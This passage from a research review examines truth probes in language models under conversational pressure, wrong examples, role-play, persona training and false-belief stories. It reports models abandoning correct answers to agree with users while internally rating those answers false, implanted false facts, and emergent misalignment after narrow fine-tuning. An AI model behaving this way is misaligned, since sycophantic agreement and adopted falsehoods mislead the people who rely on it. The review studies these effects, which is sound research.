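That is open to some doubt. The score fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, as a truth probe's score should, so only the rise when the model repeated a wrong answer is unexpected. Tran scored the answer the model gave but not its alternative, and repeating an answer might raise any answer's score. Using the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores would cancel such a shift. The result also held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models, with some support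 from Llama-3-8B.

In Tran's tests, asking again, starting a new chat or offering the option to abstain corrected at most 2 of the 81 persistent errors. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording. Stating a plausible wrong answer often made the model abandon a correct one. When a user had talked the model out of a correct answer, the probability it gave to its own answer being true fell by 0.85 on average. The model had adopted the user's answer but rated it as probably false, which looks more like compliance than persuasion.

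### After wrong examples

The opposite-day prompt contains an instruction and two wrong answers. Wrong answers alone can have a similar effect on output, and researchers looked for the cause inside models before most of the probe studies appeared. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 worked examples of tasks such as judging sentiment. In the main test, every label was wrong, and items of the same kind always got the same wrong label. With 40 examples, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with these labels than with correct ones, and 15 points lower with random labels.

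Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens passes an intermediate layer's activations through the model's final output step to find the label the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples. After that, it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this difference appeared between layers 13 and 14 on nearly all datasets.

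Stopping early therefore helped when the examples were wrong:

| Average accuracy of GPT-J | Wrong examples | Right examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything after layer 16 switched off | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Only attention heads after layer 16 switched off | 47.6% | 64.5% |

Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some late heads attended to the labels of similar examples and promoted those labels. If the prompt had labelled tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head would promote "sport" for beet as well. Removing just five of these heads from GPT-J closed 38.9% of the gap between right and wrong examples on average.

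This suggests that a more accurate answer forms first and copying then displaces it. Alternatively, the model might just be learning new names for the categories, in which case truth would not be involved. Halawi and colleagues tested this on one dataset by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". The early layers then did no better than chance, whereas they had done better than chance with the real words, so they did reflect what the labels ordinarily mean.

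Truth probes on Gemma could not avoid the effects of a conversation in the same way, by reading early layers, because the topic-related readings were already reversed at the first layers where facts were readable. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because the logit lens shows the answer a model is preparing to give and the Gemma probes score an answer already in the text. Adarsh and colleagues also found conflict in later layers. In three of the four models they studied, passages that contradicted stored knowledge kept turning the truth direction after the middle layers.

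More recent studies have applied truth probes after wrong examples. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples before exam questions. Probes trained on simple facts did almost equally well whether all five examples were right or the last three were wrong. Their readings seem to depend mainly on whether the final answer is true, not on the examples before it. But this is a mild test, because three wrong answers after two right ones do not establish a rule that the next answer should be wrong.

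The test by von Klinski and colleagues in which a scoring rule rewards false answers is much stronger. In their published example, the model has given 14 wrong answers and 2 right ones over 16 rounds before the final question, and the false answer was always the more likely continuation. These are the AUROCs of three probes:

| Probe's training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
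| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |

Probes trained on facts mostly resisted the wrong examples, but the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did not. However, the prompt gives the factual answer to every question, including the last, before the model replies. A probe could therefore pass by comparing the reply with a claim in the prompt, without using anything the model had learned. Omitting that line from the final question would be an easy check. Gemma 3 27B is also the model whose readings reversed in the chakra conversation, so resistance to wrong examples does not imply resistance to a role.

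Models' answers are still vulnerable to wrong examples. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a pseudoscientific rule, several examples that followed it, and a question about the real world. Among replies that matched either the real answer or the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of six models from 2026, gave the real answer 55% of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave it 14% of the time. In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the real answer slightly less often than the smallest model, though it was far better at learning from valid examples.

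Removing the examples helped the Qwen3 models by 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement of the rule helped by 8. Li and colleagues also traced part of the effect in Qwen3-4B to a group of units in the last few layers, which is consistent with the late copying found in 2023. They searched only the last third of the model, so earlier layers may also be involved. They did not use truth probes, so their results don't show whether the models still represented the real answer.

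### A changed role or a changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues favour the view that Gemma's representations fit the role it is playing at that moment, over the alternative that the conversation changes what the model takes to be true. One of them, Shanahan, had earlier proposed the role-play account of language models.

Part of the disagreement is over what "belief" means. Geng, Chen and colleagues, in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), define a belief shift as any change in a model's stated answers or behaviour after it has accumulated context. Both the chakra conversation and opposite day count as belief shifts by this definition, though few people would say that opposite day made Gemma believe the Earth is larger than the sun. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025),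 use "belief" to mean how strongly a model favours one underlying concept over another. In their account, both examples and steering update this belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, behaviour changed slowly over the first examples, then quickly, then levelled off, and steering moved the point at which the rapid change happened. A belief of this kind could be about which role the model is in, which would make the two interpretations compatible.

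If "belief" means the model's assessment of the world, the argument between two copies of the model is the best evidence for the role interpretation, because the readings followed the side being played. The partial recovery after self-criticism and the weak effect of stories also support this interpretation. The similarity between live and replayed conversations is less informative than Lampinen and colleagues suggest, because a model that took its context as evidence would also respond the same way to a script as to its own conversation.

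Three findings support a changed belief. The reversal survived the opposite-day training, appeared in every layer where facts were readable, and did not fully disappear when the model retracted its claims. If the model knew the facts and was only playing a role, it should still have stored them somewhere. But the researchers only looked along directions learned outside the conversations. *Believe It or Not* found a second direction that still marked implanted falsehoods as false when the usual probe had classified them as true. Finding a similar direction here, if one exists, would considerably strengthen the role interpretation.

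A third possibility is that the probe reads how well an answer fits the text so far. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), who explain that truth directions exist because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black apply truth probes to historical personas and warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. In the chakra conversation, an answer can fit the text, suit the role and match the character's belief at the same time. Farquhar and colleagues had the same difficulty when Alice's opinion was only implied.

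The study covers few conversations, since each one needs its own set of questions, and it does not explain the mechanism. The probes read activations after the answer is already in the text, so the experiments cannot show whether the model uses these directions to choose an answer. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing. A fairly simple experiment would help distinguish whether the probe reads that role or the claims in the prompt. Researchers could rewrite the chakra script so that the user makes all the claims and the model disputes them. The prompt would contain the same assertions, but the model would be playing a sceptic. If the probe reads the role, its readings should still match the facts.

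## Truth readings when a model is prompted or trained to play a person

In the chakra conversation, Gemma took on the role of a spiritual teacher over several turns without being told to. Researchers can also assign a role directly, by telling a model that it is Charles Darwin or training it to answer as he would. Sturgeon, Africa and Black did this with historical people in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026). The models played the parts convincingly, but in most cases their truth readings hardly changed.

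### Falsehoods the person would have believed

Historical people are useful here because we know a good deal about what they believed, and some of it was wrong. In 1882, Darwin would probably have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that supposedly filled all of space. A model playing Darwin should say so too, even if its own assessment is that no such thing exists. Sturgeon and colleagues sort claims by whether they are true today and whether the person would have accepted them:

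| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main test compares the two kinds of falsehood, which cover matched topics. A probe for facts should score both as false, while a probe for the persona's beliefs should score the aether claim as true and the claim about the Sun as false. A second test is continental drift, which a probe for the persona's beliefs should score as false.

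A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas. Ten are real people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, and they make the results depend less on the details of one person's life. The researchers ran the main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the most important ones on Qwen 3 8B.

They induced each persona in four ways:

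- A system prompt describes the person's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge. Darwin's prompt rules out DNA and anything after 1882, but it doesn't mention the aether.
- Biographical examples are up to 32 questions with first-person answers that fit the person but never give the name.
- Persona fine-tuning trains the model further on 300 answers that another model wrote in character.
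- Character training starts from a short document about the person's voice and worldview. Another model answers questions in line with the document, and the first model learns to prefer those answers to its own. It then trains on descriptions of itself written in character.

After both kinds of training, the persona's system prompt stayed in place during the tests.

Another model judged whether the answers were in character. On identity questions, such as name and birthplace, answers were in character 100% of the time with the system prompt, 98.4% with persona fine-tuning, and only 50.4% with all 32 biographical examples. With the examples, the model mostly did well at playing famous people but scored 0% for some obscure ones, so the probe results for this method partly come from models that had not taken on the persona.

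### Protection gap and calibrated lift

Sturgeon and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements, without chat formatting. They then placed each historical statement in a user's message and read the activations at its last token.

A persona prompt can raise or lower the scores of all statements at once, so a change in a single score means little. The researchers used two measures to deal with this. The first is the protection gap:

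protection gap = Δ(believed falsehoods) − Δ(rejected falsehoods),

where Δ is the change in the average raw score once the persona is in place. The second measure, calibrated lift, first converts each raw score s to a scale on which the average known falsehood is 0 and the average known truth is 1:

c = (s − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements in the same model. The lift is c after the intervention minus c before it.

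These invented scores show how different the two measures can look:

| Average raw score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Known truths | 3 | 2 |
| Known falsehoods | −2 | −3 |
| Falsehoods the person believed | −1 | −1.75 |
| Falsehoods the person rejected | −1 | −2.5 |

The believed falsehoods lose 0.75 points and the rejected ones lose 1.5, so the protection gap is 0.75. On the calibrated scale, the believed falsehoods rise by only 0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25. So a protection gap of 0.75 doesn't mean a claim has moved three quarters of the way from false to true.

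On Llama, the protection gap at layer 56 was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for biographical examples. It was positive for nearly every persona. The calibrated lift from persona fine-tuning was 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. After this training, believed falsehoods scored 0.43 on Llama, while claims that were true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. The lift of 0.05 implies that the believed falsehoods started at about 0.38, so they were already well away from the false end before the training. The probe apparently gives plausible old errors a middling score whoever the model is playing.

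After a system prompt, biographical examples or persona fine-tuning, probe scores for modern truths that the person would have rejected did not fall significantly relative to scores for truths the person accepted. A probe that had switched to tracking Darwin's beliefs should have given continental drift a lower score.

Even the protection gap comes only partly from the persona. At Llama's layer 30, the right person's biographical facts gave a gap of 0.88, facts about the other personas gave 0.67, and neutral facts, such as those about Antarctica, gave 0.33 to 0.36. On Qwen, however, only the right person's facts gave a positive gap. The layer 30 figures deserve less weight because at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, the probe could not tell true statements from false ones once they were in chat format. At layer 56, its AUROC on such statements was 0.92.

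### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

To see what a larger shift would look like, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful content makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice. Afterward, 6% of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then probed 200 pairs of true and false statements in each of 13 categories, from denial of historical atrocities to ordinary geography.

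The calibrated lift was 0.29 for false claims that deny atrocities and 0.27 for claims that praise the people responsible. These "historical-evil" claims averaged 0.28, more than five times the lift from persona fine-tuning, while ordinary factual falsehoods moved by only 0.01. The original model's probe gave a larger lift of 0.48 for atrocity denial, so retraining the probe did not create the effect.

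The comparison is imperfect because "Stalin was a great leader" is partly a value judgement, whereas the aether claim is about physics. But atrocity denial concerns matters of fact, and it had the largest lift. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference either. When the researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples, the lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for emergent misalignment in that comparison.

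Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview, while persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains. They point out that the truth direction turned much further under emergent misalignment. The cosine between the old and new directions (1 means no change) was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. But the 0.58 comes from layer 56 and the 0.97 from layer 30. At layer 56, the cosine was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so character training turned the direction more than emergent misalignment did.

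In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert harmless false versions of 12 facts, one at a time. With one exception, misalignment was greatest where a truth probe still scored the real fact well above the false one (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions). Training on texts that described a coherent world in which the false version was true caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This suggests that the misalignment comes from asserting something the model still represents as false, rather than from adopting a new worldview.

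Both accounts could be right, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues probed the facts used in training, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed unrelated claims about atrocities. The relationship between misalignment and truth probes is also less simple than the results for the 12 facts suggest. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, misalignment grew, but the probe became less able to distinguish the kind of answer used in training from the truth. The models still gave true answers higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

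Emergent misalignment may also be an unreliable point of comparison, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Still, Sturgeon and colleagues found the same pattern in a Qwen model they trained on insecure code, with a lift of 0.23 for atrocity denial, although only 1.3% of the model's answers were misaligned.

### Testing how deeply a model holds a claim

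A probe score is easier to interpret alongside the model's behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues took their behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues' *Believe It or Not*, which defines belief depth by whether an implanted fact affects related tasks, survives scrutiny, and has internal representations like those of genuine knowledge.

One of their false facts is that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applies this fact in related tasks, they ask it to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment costs. To test whether the model sticks to the false fact under scrutiny, they tell it that it was trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believes, or they have another model argue against the fact for four turns.

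Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods. Direct edits to the model's weights rarely changed how it handled related tasks. A persuasive system prompt did, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents per fact worked best, and most of the beliefs it produced survived challenge. False facts that contradict basic science were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

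The second kind of probe in that study detected most implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended. Even a search designed to find a difference found none for these.

*Believe It or Not* found that standard probes classified false facts implanted by a system prompt as true. In the other study, the Darwin system prompt hardly changed the probe reading for the aether claim in the same model. The first prompt states the false fact and argues for it, while the Darwin prompt never mentions the aether. This suggests that claims stated in the context influence probe readings more than a persona's unstated beliefs do, although the probes also differed in layer and format.

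Sturgeon and colleagues used two simplified tests. In the challenge test, they put a claim in the model's mouth and then had the user reply "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the reasoning test, the user asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. A judge model decided whether the reply defended the claim or was consistent with it. These are the results on Llama:

| Intervention | Probe result on the calibrated scale | Defended | Consistent reasoning |
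|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 (lift, believed falsehoods) | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 (gap between believed and rejected falsehoods) | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 (lift, historical-evil claims) | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned Darwin usually backed down while staying in character. In one exchange, he withdrew the aether claim, saying he was no physicist. Fine-tuned personas defended truths from their own era 64.9% of the time and rejected falsehoods only 0.5% of the time, so they weakly favoured the person's errors over other errors.

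Within this group, personas were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation is modest, at 0.21, and may reflect differences in how plausible the claims are. When the researchers instead used the change in score during training, which reduces that problem, the correlation was 0.15.

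For emergent misalignment, the probe result and the defence rate cover different claims. The 56% defence rate is an average over all 13 categories, and the model also defended ordinary factual falsehoods at high rates, although their truth readings had hardly moved. An appendix to the study describes this as general rigidity, but the model defended truths less often, 35% of the time.

### What character training changed

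The 0.124 for character training is the protection gap at layer 30, converted to the calibrated scale, so it isn't a lift either. In the invented example above, the same calculation gives 0.15, three times the lift, because it also counts the fall in rejected falsehoods. At layer 56, character training scored 0.201 on this measure and persona fine-tuning scored within 0.04 of zero.

That difference depends on the probe. The figures come from probes that the researchers retrained on each fine-tuned model. With the original model's probe, the character-training gap at layer 56 shrinks from 0.201 to 0.04. On Qwen, the two methods even swap places:

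| Calibrated gap on Qwen 3 8B | Retrained probe | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.047 | 0.089 |
| Character training | 0.089 | 0.050 |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that retraining a probe for each prompt can give misleading results. On one set of trials, in which the prompt told a model to lie to certain listeners, a probe retrained for that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080. A probe trained on another prompt and left unchanged had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same trials. Comparing retrained probes therefore mixes changes in the model with changes in the probe.

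Sturgeon and colleagues partly answer this concern. When they kept the original direction on Llama but recalculated the scores that count as 0 and 1, the gap rose to 0.39 and was positive for all 15 personas. The readings did shift along the original direction, though the size of the shift is uncertain.

Character training also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. A retrained probe scored these truths lower relative to truths the person accepted, but the original probe did not show this drop.

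The high defence rate could still come from role-playing rather than belief. Character training rewards answers that fit the person's worldview, and the persona's system prompt is present during the test, so a model that was only playing the part would also defend the aether. A harder test would use the instruction in *Believe It or Not* to answer according to what the model actually believes. Asking the model to step out of character first would make the test harder still.

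### A separate direction for what the persona believed

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the truth probe was detecting what the persona would endorse by training a second probe to separate believed from rejected falsehoods. The second probe was 95.2% accurate, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, about as close to zero as for two random directions. The truth probe gave the two kinds of falsehood similar average scores, −1.10 and −0.97, well below the 0.41 for accepted truths.

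This rules out the simplest version of the worry, in which one direction represents both "true" and "the sort of thing people of that era believed". The check also helps with character training, where 61% of the calibrated gap remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen after the researchers removed the second direction from the activations.

The truth probe may still read the current speaker's belief, even though it scores both collections of sentences alike and is at right angles to the second probe. The second probe learned to tell the two collections apart, which it could do from their content or wording without representing any particular person. A modern assistant would judge the claims in both collections false, so a probe for the assistant's beliefs would also score them alike and could also be at right angles to the second probe. The better evidence that the truth probe does not read the speaker's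 belief is that the aether claim's score barely moved towards "true" when the model was made to play Darwin.

Even that evidence is incomplete, because the statements were in the user's message. If a truth probe reflects the beliefs of whoever is speaking, it should reflect the user's beliefs there, not Darwin's.

### Why conversations reversed the readings and personas did not

The position of the statement is one of several differences from the experiments in which Lampinen and colleagues found reversed readings:

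| | Historical personas | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
| What the probe scores | A statement in the user's message | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply |
| Topic | Old errors the prompt usually doesn't mention | The subject of the conversation |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements without chat format | Questions in chat format, with and without opposite day |
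| Measure | Movement of false statements | Difference between right and wrong answers to a question |

Sturgeon and colleagues say their results hold when the statement is in the model's own turn, but the appendix they cite describes a different check and gives no results for that case.

The nearest thing to a test comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who gave models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They collected each model's answers to about 100 questions per persona, with and without the persona. Then they placed both answers after the persona prompt as if the model had given them there, and checked whether probes ranked the factual answer higher. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over 15 personas:

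| Probe's training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.607 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 0.885 |
| Replies as above, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 |

Putting the answer in the model's own turn is therefore not enough to reverse a truth reading, and results differ greatly between probes. The probe trained on an assistant's replies did much better than the one trained on plain statements, but they differed in more than chat format. The first probe read layer 20 at the token that ends the reply, while the second read layer 18 at the last token of the statement. The earlier layer may partly explain the second probe's weak result, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that their own plain-text probe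 worked on chat text only in deeper layers.

The third probe in the table had an AUROC of at least 0.900 on all three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, the model whose readings reversed in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on prompts that call for wrong answers. So the choice of model, the position of the answer and this kind of training are not enough to explain the contrast, even together.

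The measure probably doesn't explain this result either. Lift could miss a reversal in which the truth's score fell while the falsehood's did not change. But the scores of modern truths did not drop significantly under the lighter personas, and an AUROC well above 0.5 means that factual answers still mostly ranked higher.

The remaining explanations are the topic and the conversation itself. In the chakra script, the model had already made claims about chakras, and readings on unrelated facts stayed mostly correct. Nothing in Darwin's prompt concerns the aether, so the aether claim resembles one of those unrelated facts. The prompted facts in *Believe It or Not* did read as true, which also fits this explanation. Mentioning a false claim is probably not enough to shift the readings this much, since science-fiction stories moved Gemma's readings far less than the conversations did.

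In another test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt states the character's belief without asserting it. The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt says the reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.621, the chat-format version 0.791, and the one trained with wrong-answer instructions 1.000. A stated belief can evidently disturb some probes, but it did not reverse any of these three.

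No study has yet separated all these differences. Von Klinski and colleagues did not compare the same statement in the user's and the model's turns, and they used single questions instead of long conversations. A direct test would have Llama discuss light as Darwin for ten turns and defend the aether throughout. Researchers could then use one fixed probe to score both the aether claim and another of Darwin's errors that nobody had mentioned, placing each in the user's message and in the model's reply. If only the aether claim's scores changed, the claims made in the conversation would matter more than the persona. If the scores for both errors changed, but only in the model's reply, the probe would be tracking the speaker's beliefs.

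## Probes for what a story's character believes

Unlike a model playing Darwin, a model reading about someone who is mistaken doesn't have to speak for that person. Several groups have trained probes on such stories to test whether the activations represent a character's belief separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) make a bold claim in their title, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. Their evidence is fairly good for "others" but much weaker for "self", because of how they defined the labels.

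### Noor and the oat milk

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble away and leaves the room, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who names the marble's real location has not separated Sally's belief from the facts.

Zhu and colleagues used BigToM, a collection of written stories with the same structure. Noor, a barista, fills a milk pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. The researchers add a statement about the pitcher and give it two labels, one for whether it is true for Noor, the protagonist, and one for whether it is true for an all-knowing observer of the story:

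| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The swap happens in both versions, so the observer's label depends only on the statement. Noor's label also depends on what she saw, which makes it a harder target for a linear probe. Suppose the activations held just two separate features: x, which is 1 if the statement says "almond" and 0 if it says "oat", and v, which is 1 if Noor saw the swap and 0 if she didn't. A linear probe would compute ax + bv + c, and this would have to be positive exactly when the statement is true for Noor:

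- almond, seen: a + b + c > 0
- oat, not seen: c > 0
- almond, not seen: a + c < 0
- oat, seen: b + c < 0

The first two lines add up to a + b + 2c > 0 and the last two to a + b + 2c < 0, so no weights satisfy all of these inequalities. A linear probe can get the observer's label right from x alone, but it can get Noor's label right only if the model has already combined the contents of the pitcher with what Noor saw.

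### Probes on single attention heads

Zhu and colleagues ran the stories through Mistral-7B-Instruct and saved the output of every attention head at the final token. For each head, they trained two logistic regression probes, one to predict the observer's label and one to predict Noor's. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's label accurately in all but the first layers, and those in the middle layers were the most accurate. Most probes for Noor's label did no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on held-out stories.

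Choosing the best of so many heads makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, heads that did well by chance would probably be scattered through the model, and these were close together. Since the two simple features are not enough to explain the result, it is decent evidence that the model had inferred something about Noor's point of view. Nobody had asked it to, since the statement about the pitcher doesn't mention her.

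Word repetition may be a simpler explanation for how a head predicts the observer's label. In Noor's story, "oat milk" appears three times before the statement and "almond milk" once. If other stories share this pattern, a head that registers how often the statement's words have already appeared could predict the observer's label without following the plot.

In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach with models that process video as well as text. In their tests, two agents move through a grid of three rooms, and an agent behind a closed door cannot see what happens outside. In one model, LLaVA-Next-Video, many heads from the middle layers onwards separated correct from incorrect statements of an agent's belief. The grid world is much simpler than BigToM, which may be why so many more heads did so.

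### Steering towards the character's view

A probe might find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues also steered the heads while the model answered questions about what Noor believes. Steering along the direction for Noor's label alone had little effect. They then trained a probe to distinguish all four rows of the table above and steered along its direction for "true for the protagonist, false for the observer", which they call the joint direction.

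In the following results, "both right" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in the version where Noor sees the swap and in the version where she doesn't. The last column follows from the other three (true belief + false belief − 2 × both right):

| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both right | Only one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
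| Mistral-7B, random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, away from the observer's view | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B, joint direction | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-7B, joint direction | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

False-belief accuracy alone can be misleading, because a model that always named the pitcher's original contents would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. The joint direction pushes the model towards that answer, oat milk, because Noor believes the pitcher contains it and the observer believes it doesn't.

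On Mistral-7B, steering doubled false-belief accuracy from 0.33 to 0.66 but lowered true-belief accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85. The share of stories with both answers right nearly doubled. On DeepSeek-7B, that share barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, and steering along a random direction did slightly better. When only one answer was right, the model had usually named the same milk whether or not Noor saw the swap. Such cases became rarer on Mistral-7B but more common on DeepSeek-7B, where steering therefore seems to have replaced one bias with another.

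The joint direction also carried over partly to questions about what the character will do next. The share with both answers right rose from 0.26 to 0.33 on Mistral-7B and from 0.31 to 0.37 on DeepSeek-7B. Zhu and colleagues found that the direction was affected most by words relevant to working out the character's belief, which described the character's wishes and first actions, the event that changed things, and whether the character noticed it.

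### Is the observer the model itself?

Zhu and colleagues infer that the model has representations that "reflect its own belief status based on the full information provided", which is the "self" in their paper's title. They base this on the heads where probes recover the observer's label. But that label records what the story says happened, so in the terms used for truth probes it is a claim in the prompt. A probe that reads it need not be reading anything the model believes about the world.

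The model's only source of information about Noor's pitcher is the story, so any belief it has about the pitcher must come from there. These data therefore cannot distinguish the two readings. A view from outside the story also does not have to belong to anyone. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that sorts the beliefs in a story by who holds them, has a separate category for facts that the narrator establishes and no character believes.

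To separate the readings, researchers would need three views and at least three possible answers. BigToM offers only two answers per story, so if the model, the story and the character each had a view, at least two of them would have to agree. An invented story with room for all three might run: "The Eiffel Tower has stood in Rome since it was built. Tomas, who once changed trains in Paris and again in Madrid, thinks it stands in Lyon." The model has learned that the tower is in Paris. Four statements of the form "The Eiffel Tower stands in …" then give each reading its own pattern:

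| What the probe reads | Paris | Rome | Lyon | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own belief | True | False | False | False |
| What the story states | False | True | False | False |
| What Tomas believes | False | False | True | False |

Madrid shows how a city scores just for being mentioned. The experiment would go as follows:

1. Train the protagonist and observer probes on ordinary stories like Noor's, and a truth probe on plain facts.
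2. Write many stories like the one about Tomas, with different landmarks, so that each city appears equally often as the real location, the story's location and the character's guess.
3. Apply all three probes to these stories without retraining them.
4. Repeat with versions in which the story gets the location right, or in which Tomas does.

The word "self" would be justified if the observer probe favoured Paris, but it seems more likely to favour Rome, which would mean that it tracks what the story says. The truth probe's result is harder to predict. In *Believe It or Not*, a persuasive prompt made standard probes score false facts as true, whereas science-fiction stories hardly changed the probe readings for Gemma 3 27B. A story written as a news report might therefore give a different result from a fairy tale.

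*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) provides part of the material needed to test probes for a character's belief. It sets claims in the prompt against facts the model has learned, for example by asserting that a person who worked in Paris worked in London. Some versions attribute the claim to an encyclopaedia and others to an anonymous Reddit post, which would be a convenient way to vary how much weight the story deserves. However, the prompts don't include a character whose belief differs from both the claim and the learned fact.

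Another check would be whether the attention heads that best separate true facts from false ones are also the best observer heads. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, trained truth probes on single heads and found them particularly promising as evidence of belief-like representations. If the same heads were best at both tasks, the model might be using one mechanism for the world and for a story. Even then, that mechanism could be tracking what the text so far supports.

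### Model size, controls and prompt wording

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) extended the BigToM probes to twelve models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Their probes used each layer's full activations at the final token instead of the activations of single heads.

The observer's label was easy to predict from every model. Accuracy approached 100% within the first layers, and even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. A model that small is unlikely to have a considered view of the pitcher, so a shallow cue in the wording is a more likely explanation. Such a cue may also explain some of the success in larger models.

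The results for Noor's label were different. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and depended on the model's size. It was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B, though Llama-2 had trained on nearly seven times as much text. Chat or instruction training raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points on Llama-2-7B and 26 on Pythia-6.9B, but made little difference to Llama-2-70B.

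Bortoletto and colleagues ran two controls to check that the probes were not exploiting spurious patterns. In one, they shuffled the labels before training, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. This result was almost certain, because nothing in a new story can predict a random label. Shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and every cue, shallow or deep, so this control cannot show which kind the original probes relied on. In the other control, they reduced the activations to the few directions along which they varied most. The probes kept most of their accuracy without thousands of adjustable weights, which makes overfitting less of a worry, but a shallow cue could also lie along those directions.

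The most useful result concerns wording. The researchers made four small changes to the prompts, none of which alters what Noor believes at the end:

| Change to the prompt | Expected effect | Accuracy on the protagonist's label |
|---|---|---|
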